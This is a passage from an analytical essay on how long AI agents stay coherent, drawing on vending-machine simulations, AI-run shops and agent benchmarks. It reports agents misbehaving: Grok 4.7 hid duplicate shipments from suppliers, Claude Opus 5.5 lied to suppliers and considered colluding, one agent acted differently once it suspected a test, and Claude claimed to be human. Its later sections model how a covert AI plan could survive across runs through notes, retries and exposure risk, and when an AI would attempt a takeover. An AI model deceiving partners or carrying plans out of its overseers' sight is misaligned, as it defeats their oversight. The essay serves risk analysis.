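That conclusion is probably right, but the correlation is poor evidence for it. It is based on only nine model averages and rises to 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and worst results are identical to the cent, which suggests they come from a single run. Even a strong correlation wouldn't prove that full memory caused the failures, because a model that does more each day fills its memory sooner and may also run into its first serious problem sooner.

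Results for individual models are better evidence. On average, Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its memory filled, so a full memory can't explain most of its failures. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger memory when Backlund and Petersson varied the limit between 10,000 and 60,000 tokens. This fits context rot, though there were only five runs at each setting and the results varied a lot.

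Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled, so losing its earliest messages didn't immediately stop it. But the software continued to drop messages every day, and an agent may not need a lost fact until weeks later. Saving the fact helps only if the agent reads it again. Sonnet wrote a long summary to its scratchpad each day but never retrieved one.

All the models also used their tools much less after about day 120, and o3-mini spent long periods only waiting for the next day. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini, sales didn't increase, and the agent seemed to get stuck waiting.

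### The leading models in 2026

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lasts a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers can demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders. The score is the money in the agent's account at the end, averaged over five runs.

Andon Labs attributes success partly to consistency. The best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of getting worse. The leaderboard gives averages, which could hide an occasional collapse, but the margins of error limit how bad any one run can have been. Suppose that one of *n* runs ends *d* below the average. The other runs must then be *d*/(*n* − 1) above it on average, and the standard error is smallest if they are all equal. In that case it is exactly *d*/(*n* − 1). With five runs, therefore,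 none can be more than four standard errors below the average:

lowest possible run = average − 4 × standard error

The last column applies this formula to the ten leading models in Andon Labs' September table:

| Model | Average balance | Lowest possible run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 | $2,800 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 | $6,200 |
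| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± $1,338 | $4,300 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 ± $1,604 | $2,600 |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 ± $1,084 | $4,000 |
| GLM-5.3 | $8,164 ± $787 | $5,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 ± $1,367 | $2,500 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 ± $1,346 | $2,100 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343 ± $373 | $5,900 |

The formula treats the published margins as standard errors. If they are standard deviations, the worst runs must have been even closer to the average. Either way, all 50 runs ended with at least four times the starting money. None of these models had a run like Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst one, in which it sold nothing.

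A run could still have made money early and then broken down. The list also includes only the ten models with the highest averages, and one disastrous run might lower a model's average enough to keep it off. Some fairly recent models do fail. Grok 4.3 averaged $35, less than a tenth of the starting balance.

Five runs are also too few to find rare failures. If a model collapsed in 10% of its runs, it would still have a 59% chance of getting through five without a collapse. YC-Bench, another one-year simulation, tested 12 models with three random seeds each. A model with the same 10% collapse rate would have a 73% chance of getting through three runs without a collapse.

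Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published the day after that table, gives results for newer models. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, second only to GPT-6 Astra. Grok 4.7 made $10,537, about 300 times as much as Grok 4.3. But Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than Claude Opus 5, so a newer model doesn't always do better.

### Staying in business but earning too little

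Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the simulated year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. GPT-6 Astra earned about a quarter of that. Nobody has shown that a person would reach $63,000, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The best score has been rising by about $822 a month, and at that rate it would take almost five years to reach $63,000.

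According to Andon Labs, the top models earn more partly because they find better suppliers or negotiate harder, so a model could earn less without being less coherent.

Agents that suspect they are being tested can also score lower. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) (roughly, "AI runs a vending machine for a year; Claude suspects an exam and comes 12th") reports on Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The agent recognised the test and recalled details of the *Vending-Bench* paper. It treated a supplier's closure as a trap and suspected that customer complaints were test questions. It also placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices. Its low score may therefore be weak evidence of how long it could run a business it believed was real.

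The better agents still make plenty of mistakes. Andon Labs notes that models misremember prices all the time, so it doesn't count every false price in an email to a supplier as a lie. A wrong price might cost a few dollars, but it doesn't end the business, so an agent can score well in the simulation with an error rate that would ruin a task in which every step had to be right.

Agents can also keep behaving badly for a long time. Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments from suppliers and wrote this into its notes as a policy, so notes can preserve harmful practices as well as useful ones. When Claude Opus 5.5 competed with other agents, it considered colluding with them about thirty times and rejected the idea every time, although it lied to suppliers.

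In *MerchantBench*, agents run an online shop for a simulated year, choosing products and setting prices. Their decisions limit what they can do later, and some decisions take longer than others to show results. Over 48 year-long runs, the best configuration earned 27.3% of what humans earned on average. Agents gradually stopped acting or checked a narrower range of information.

This kind of decline is harder to notice than an obvious failure such as an email to the FBI. An agent that checks only its best-selling product may look busy and sensible while the rest of the shop goes wrong. A scaffold could prompt it to review everything once a week, but the scaffold would need to track what the agent had stopped checking. The best vending agents used their tools at a steady rate, which rules out a general slowdown. Their attention could still have narrowed, because an agent can make the same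 number of calls while checking fewer things.

### Where longer tasks break

Year-long simulations don't show whether an agent would have done better on a shorter version of the same work. *HORIZON*, the set of tests in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, addresses this by lengthening tasks in a controlled way. It defines a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions that would complete it, so repeating a mistake 50 times doesn't make a task longer. Buying headphones for under $200, for example, has a length of eight actions.

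The researchers lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps in the middle or joining several tasks. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on more than 700 tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and collected over 3,100 runs. Success fell sharply once tasks passed a certain length, which depended on the kind of work. Performance on websites collapsed after a small increase, while agents managed longer tasks with databases and operating systems. Robot tasks got much harder with a little extra length.

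There may therefore be no single number of steps at which an agent stops working. Comparisons between areas also need care, because one added subtask can mean two or three more database operations but only one or two more operating system checks.

Part of the decline would happen even if agents never lost coherence, because when a test joins separate tasks, each one is another chance to fail. To measure how much the length itself hurts, researchers would have to compare an agent's result on the joined tasks with the result they would expect from its success rates on the separate tasks.

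The researchers used an AI judge to classify why runs failed. Problems in carrying out the work, such as poor plans, misunderstood instructions and mistakes that built on earlier ones, made up 72.5% of the failures. The other 27.5% came from memory limits, forgotten constraints and false assumptions, so by this count forgetting caused at most 27.5% of the failures. Poor planning was especially damaging because it often came early in a run.

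The breakdown by cause is approximate. On a sample of 40 failed runs, two human experts agreed moderately well about the causes (a score of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The judge's labels matched one human annotator's more closely (0.84), possibly because it had learned that person's way of applying the categories.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* argues that better models alone are unlikely to solve these problems and that agents need better planning and memory systems. But the study tested only two models, neither of them a leading one when it appeared in April 2026, so it can't settle the question. The vending results suggest that better models can help a great deal. On the same simulated business, Grok's average rose from $35 with version 4.3 to more than $10,000 with version 4.7. That improvement may not carry over to many of *HORIZON*'s tasks, which need every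 part to succeed, whereas the vending models could lose money on a bad decision and carry on.

### Agents in charge of real shops

News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes a shop that Andon Labs opened in San Francisco in April 2026. The shop's manager is Luna, an agent that uses Anthropic's Claude models. Luna had a $100,000 budget, a company credit card and internet access. It chose the stock, advertised jobs and interviewed about 20 applicants by video call.

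After the shop opened, Luna wrote an attendance policy, then lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna let the lateness continue for months. Andon Labs' staff eventually prompted it to search its memory for existing policies and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissing the employee, which the staff did after reviewing the decision.

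The policy was still stored, but Luna had no reason to look for it at the right moment until people gave it one. Storing the information wasn't enough, just as saved histories didn't help Salle and colleagues' coding agents.

Leniency may have been a problem as well as forgetting. In July, an employee said they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna recorded this as "no issue". An agent that is reluctant to discipline people won't necessarily enforce a policy just because it remembers it.

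Luna also has more support than an agent in a simulation. Another system checks Luna's behaviour against its instructions and alerts Andon Labs if it breaks a rule, and staff can step in by sending it a message. The shop has been open for months and has made sales but no profit. This shows that an AI agent can keep a shop open with people's help, but not that it could do so alone.

Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026; roughly, "Handing a café to an 'AI boss'") reported in November on a different problem at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm. In the summer, an agent called Mona noticed that the café was throwing away unsold pastries and stopped ordering any pastries or fresh food. Months later, the only food on sale was a packaged chocolate ball that keeps well at room temperature. Customers came in at lunchtime, found nothing to eat and left. The café was still not making a profit.

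Mona seems to have stuck to its decision very consistently. The decision reduced waste but also reduced sales, and Mona apparently never reconsidered it even as customers left. An agent can stay coherent in this sense for months and still run a business badly. The report doesn't make clear how much Mona knew about the lost customers, so poor information may have contributed to the failure as well as poor judgement.

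Agents running real shops have also broken down in stranger ways. In an early experiment described by Anthropic, a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's office, lost money, and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Some of the losses came from employees who persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes far below cost. The vending simulations had no customers trying to trick the agent like this.

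### A software project in 11 days

Jarred Sumner has described how agents helped him port Bun, the program he created to run JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust in 11 days. One engineer supervised about 50 agent workflows. That is an impressive amount of work for 11 days, but no single agent run had to keep the whole project on course.

A workflow that handles one part of the program can start with a fresh context, which makes coherence much easier to maintain. If it goes wrong, the engineer can discard its work and keep the rest. The engineer can also notice when two workflows have made incompatible choices, which may not be apparent from either workflow's context alone.

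A port is also unusually easy to check, because the new program should do what the old one does. Running both on the same input can expose an error even when nobody has written down the right answer. An agent designing a new product has no old program to compare against. The Bun project is therefore stronger evidence of what agents can do with good checks and human supervision than of how long one agent can follow a plan.

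Among these cases, *Vending-Bench 2* comes closest to measuring coherence in a single run. Its instructions tell the agent that it will get no additional help, and the best models stay profitable over thousands of messages. But they use notes and reminders, so the result doesn't show how much the model itself keeps track of.

Researchers could test this by stopping the agent halfway through the year and giving its notes to a fresh copy of the same model. If the new copy did just as well for the rest of the year, the notes would contain almost everything needed to run the business. If it did worse, the original agent's recent context must have contained something useful that the notes left out. Repeating the test without the notes would show how quickly the business declined. The same method would work for coding projects, where the files and tests may already contain most of what a new agent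 needs to know.

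## Would a limit on one run stop an extended plan?

If agents lose track of long tasks, an agent with a harmful aim might also lose track of a long scheme. Some people find this reassuring. Their argument has three steps:

1. Large-scale harm requires a plan with many steps that depend on one another.
2. A single agent run can't stay coherent for that many steps.
3. So a single run can't carry out the plan.

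The conclusion follows from the premises, but it covers only a single run. The limit would stop the plan altogether only if the plan couldn't pass from one run to the next.

The argument is most convincing when it is limited to present agents and treats coherence as one of several things a dangerous agent would need. Menon and colleagues write that agents' inability to hold on to goals over long contexts currently mitigates the risk of deception and manipulation. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, lists "adequate execution coherence" among the conditions for an AI to seek power in ways its developers didn't intend. The AI has to carry out the plan it chose instead of abandoning it for other priorities. People often fail to do this too, for instance when they resolve to go to the gym every day and then stop going. An AI that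 failed this condition might not gain much power even if it were capable and badly motivated.

This protection may not last. Menon and colleagues found almost no drift in newer models over 30 steps, and they warn that agents that resist drift may also resist correction. Carlsmith expects developers to build coherent agents on purpose, because customers want agents that can finish a week-long coding project or run a company.

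### How much a plan has to remember

A plan that takes a year doesn't have to contain a year of dependent steps. Waiting adds almost nothing to an agent's context, and behaving well under observation mostly means doing the assigned work. If a harmful aim came from training, it is in the model's weights, so every call starts with it and compacting the context can't remove it.

An agent may not need to remember its plan either. A chess player returning to a game after a break can find a good move by looking at the board. Similarly, an agent that had gained money or access could work out its next step from its current position. This would work only if each new run led to a plan compatible with the earlier ones. Hägele and colleagues found that models' mistakes on long tasks vary a great deal between attempts, which suggests that separate runs might undo one another's work.

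Deception is harder to reconstruct. An agent that has lied must keep its later statements consistent with the lie, but it can't work out from its current position what it told to whom. The covert part of a plan may therefore need more memory than the rest.

Waiting also carries risks unrelated to memory. Further training could change the AI's goals, or its developer could replace it with a newer model. An AI that took these risks seriously would have a reason to prefer a shorter plan, which would require less coherence but leave less time to prepare.

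### Passing the plan to another run

If the plan is in external state, a run needs to recover the goal rather than remember it. Suppose that each run continues from the notes of the one before. A run that is following the plan loses track of it with probability *a*, and a run that has lost track returns to it with probability *b*. Over a long chain, the share of runs that follow the plan approaches

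*b* / (*a* + *b*)

If *a* is 10% and no run ever recovers, the chance that the plan survives 50 runs is about 0.5%. If half of the lost runs recover by rereading the notes, about 83% of runs follow the plan, however long the chain gets. The ability to recover can therefore matter more than how long any one run follows the plan.

The notes help only if the agent reads them at the right time, which Luna, the shop manager, failed to do. A scaffold can partly solve this problem by loading the same file at the start of every run.

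A covert plan is harder still, because people or other AI systems can also read the notes. Writing the plan down creates evidence, but without a written plan, later runs must reconstruct it from the model's trained motives and the state of the world. In the example above, one run in six has also lost track of the plan. Such a run wastes some time on an ordinary project, but on a covert one it might report the notes as alarming.

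### Losing restraint before ambition

Loss of memory could also make an agent more dangerous. In the compaction experiments by Salle and colleagues, and by others, summaries tended to keep the objective and lose the prohibitions. Chen and colleagues explain that a summary written to preserve task-relevant information is likely to omit a constraint that won't come up until the agent violates it.

Carlsmith distinguishes an AI's ambition (how much it values the power it could gain) from its inhibition (how much it dislikes what it would have to do to gain it). If long runs weaken inhibition faster than ambition, an agent could become more willing to do harm before it becomes too confused to carry it out. Suppose an objective has a 99% chance of surviving each compaction and a prohibition has a 90% chance. After ten compactions, the agent has a 59% chance of having kept its objective but lost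 the prohibition. After 50, the chance is 60%.

This is an inference from benign tasks. The agents in those experiments were writing software and sorting email, and none had a harmful plan that could have survived or disappeared. There are two reasons to doubt that the pattern would carry over:

- Some restraints are in the model's weights or the system prompt, where compaction can't remove them.
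- A hidden aim that conflicts with the assigned task isn't needed to continue that task. A summary might drop it for the same reason it drops a prohibition.

The pattern is more worrying for an agent that pursues its user's goal by unacceptable means. Such an agent has an ordinary reason to keep the goal in its summaries but no comparable reason to keep the limits on how it may pursue that goal.

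An agent could also remember an intermediate goal and forget what it was for. Menon and colleagues give the example of a literature review, which is a step towards a finished research project, and warn that confusing intermediate goals with final ones could have severe consequences in more advanced models. An agent told to raise money for a project might forget the project but steadily keep raising money.

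### Which runs belong to one agent?

An agent that continues from a summary is in the same position as a fresh copy of the model given the same text and files. Nothing in the model's input distinguishes the two, so calling one a continued run and the other a new run is a convention.

Whether one run can sustain a long plan therefore depends on what counts as a run. If a run ends when its context fills up, it plausibly can't, but an agent that continues from a summary might still carry out the plan. If a run includes all the work that continues from the same notes, the limit would be a real obstacle to the plan, but the evidence for it is much weaker. For example, the best vending machine agents stayed profitable for a simulated year with the help of notes and reminders.

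*Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) describes an overflowing context window as a failure to preserve the agent's identity, and argues that better retrieval alone won't fix it. According to the paper, people can keep their identity despite severe memory loss because identity depends on several systems in the brain. It proposes spreading an agent's identity over several stores in the same way.

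*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) instead defines the agent by its stored identity, memory and code. On this view, the agent can move to another server or switch models and remain the same agent. The paper uses "identity" in a practical sense and makes no claim about consciousness. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) bases a test on a similar idea. An identity is stored once, and the agent then answers questions in 32 new conversations that share the stored state but not the dialogue.

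A third approach counts agents by their goals. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) ask how the law could hold AI agents responsible for harm when those agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear. They argue that the law should look for stable groups of AIs with coherent goals, because a penalty deters an agent only if it affects something the agent cares about.

They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty cares only about herself, punishing Anna for Betty's crimes won't deter Betty. If each twin is satisfied as long as one of them succeeds, punishing only one won't deter them, so the law has to treat them as a single agent.

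Carlsmith suggests a simpler rule, under which one AI is one copy of a set of weights, though he expects it to have some counterintuitive results. The choice affects what a limit on one agent would cover:

| What counts as one agent | What a limit on its coherence would cover |
|---|---|
| One context window | Work done before the first compaction |
| One copy of the weights (Carlsmith) | Everything that copy does, but not work it hands to other copies |
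| Stored identity and memory (*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*) | Every run that continues from the same stored state, even on another model |
| AIs with the same coherent goals (Arbel and colleagues) | Every run that works towards those goals |

Whether a plan survives the end of a run depends partly on the goals of the model's copies. Arbel and colleagues point out that if all the copies share the same goals, ending one conversation doesn't stop the pursuit of those goals. But some goals are satisfied only if a particular agent achieves them. A person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. If a copy wanted power only for itself, it would have little reason to leave its plan to a successor, so a limit on one run would be a barrier.

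Even copies with the same goals have to coordinate. Carlsmith points out that a single copy is coordinated with itself by default, whereas several copies must be both able and willing to work together, and people can monitor the messages between them. When runs follow one another, those messages are the notes each run leaves for the next. A limit on each run would therefore make an extended plan depend on notes that overseers may be able to inspect or block.

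### What retries cost

Retries are another way around the limit, but they add to the cost. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, an agent needs 1/*p* attempts on average for each success. An economic analysis posted online in early 2026 applied this formula to Hamilton's Weibull curve. It assumed a 50% horizon of 5 hours, a shape number *κ* of 0.7, and computing costs of $17.60 per hour of human-equivalent work.

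Under these assumptions, an agent would complete a 40-hour task only 5% of the time. Each success would cost about $13,700 in computing, while a person paid $150 an hour would do the task for $6,000. If a person also spent a fifth of the time the task would take them reviewing each attempt, the total cost per success would rise to about $37,000. Human review would be the larger cost, so cheaper computing would help much less than a longer time horizon.

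The analysis estimated that agents would reach a 50% success rate on month-long plans, equivalent to 160 hours of human work, in January 2029. That estimate assumed that time horizons double every seven months. With the four-month doubling time in more recent reports, the same calculation gives October 2027.

These costs limit companies more clearly than they limit an agent acting without permission, which wouldn't pay people to review its work but would lose the information those reviews provide. Cheap computing could also lead companies to supervise agents less, because letting an agent retry may cost less than paying someone to watch it. Agents could then carry out many short runs unsupervised, which a limit on run length wouldn't prevent.

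The analysis also claimed that dividing a plan between fresh agents makes it less likely to succeed, because each new agent goes back to the risky early part of a run. This is true only if the risk of failure falls during a run, and METR's data can't show that it does. The table gives the chance of completing a 160-hour plan when the 50% horizon is 40 hours, assuming equally difficult work throughout and perfect handovers:

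| Risk of failure during a run | One 160-hour run | Ten 16-hour runs, one attempt each |
|---|---|---|
| Falls (*k* = 0.7) | 16% | 3% |
| Constant (*k* = 1) | 6% | 6% |
| Rises (*k* = 2) | 0.002% | 33% |

If the risk rises as a run goes on, as Zhao's estimates suggest for some models, fresh starts help a lot. A limit on long runs would then be a reason to split the plan into shorter runs.

Retrying each part separately helps even when the risk of failure falls over time. With *k* = 0.7, an agent that could recognise each failed part and safely repeat it would finish the plan in about 230 hours of work on average, compared with about 1,000 if it repeated the whole plan until it succeeded. When parts can be checked and mistakes can be reversed, a limit on one run therefore means a long plan takes more work, but doesn't prevent it.

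### When one mistake ends the plan

A covert plan often can't rely on retries, because a failed attempt may reveal it. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, exposes the plan with probability *d*, and otherwise fails without changing anything. If the agent keeps trying until it either succeeds or is exposed, its overall chance of success is

*p* / (*p* + *d*)

With a 16% chance of success per attempt, the agent would eventually succeed 94% of the time if 1% of attempts exposed it, and 44% of the time if 20% did. If every failure exposed it, retrying would not raise its chance above 16%.

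Running many efforts at once has the same weakness. It protects an ordinary project against the failure of any one part. But if each of 100 covert efforts has an independent 1% chance of being discovered, there is a 63% chance that at least one exposes the plan. If the efforts are connected, that discovery could end all of them.

A covert agent also lacks good feedback. A programmer can run tests to find mistakes, but a covert agent can't ask its overseers whether they suspect it. If they say nothing, they may have noticed nothing or may be watching to learn more. The agent's errors can therefore go uncorrected, as LeCun's formula assumes.

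Such a plan would need very high reliability. If it had 20 steps at which a mistake meant discovery, the agent would have to get each one right 96.6% of the time for a 50% chance of avoiding discovery, and 99.5% of the time for a 90% chance. The 50% time horizon is little help here, and the 99% horizon is very uncertain. METR's results also don't separate conspicuous failures from harmless ones, and many failures might go unnoticed. An action that succeeded might still arouse suspicion.

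Unreliability could also discourage an AI from trying. Carlsmith compares the decision to that of an employee who is considering stealing from her company. She weighs the money against her present job, her reluctance to steal and the consequences of getting caught. If an AI values success at *S*, failure at *F* and not trying at *N*, and simply weighs outcomes by their probabilities, it will try only if its estimated chance of success is above

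(*N* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*)

If success is worth 10 to an AI, failure −10 and not trying 1, then trying is better than not trying only when the chance of success is above 55%. This threshold offers less protection if the AI overestimates its own reliability, or if it expects a bad outcome whether it tries or not.

An agent that does poorly on ordinary work might do better when pursuing a goal of its own. If it makes careless mistakes from lack of ability, it should make them in a harmful plan too. But if it can do better and aims only to make its work look finished, it might take more care over something it valued. Most tests of coherence measure how well agents pursue goals that people chose for them, so they can't rule out this second possibility.

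The protection that an AI's irreversible mistakes give people also depends on people being able to stop the plan once they discover it. Carlsmith points out that an AI able to take over easily, and in many different ways, could largely ignore the consequences of failure. Exposure would no longer end such an AI's plan, so it would have much less need for a long, error-free period of secrecy.
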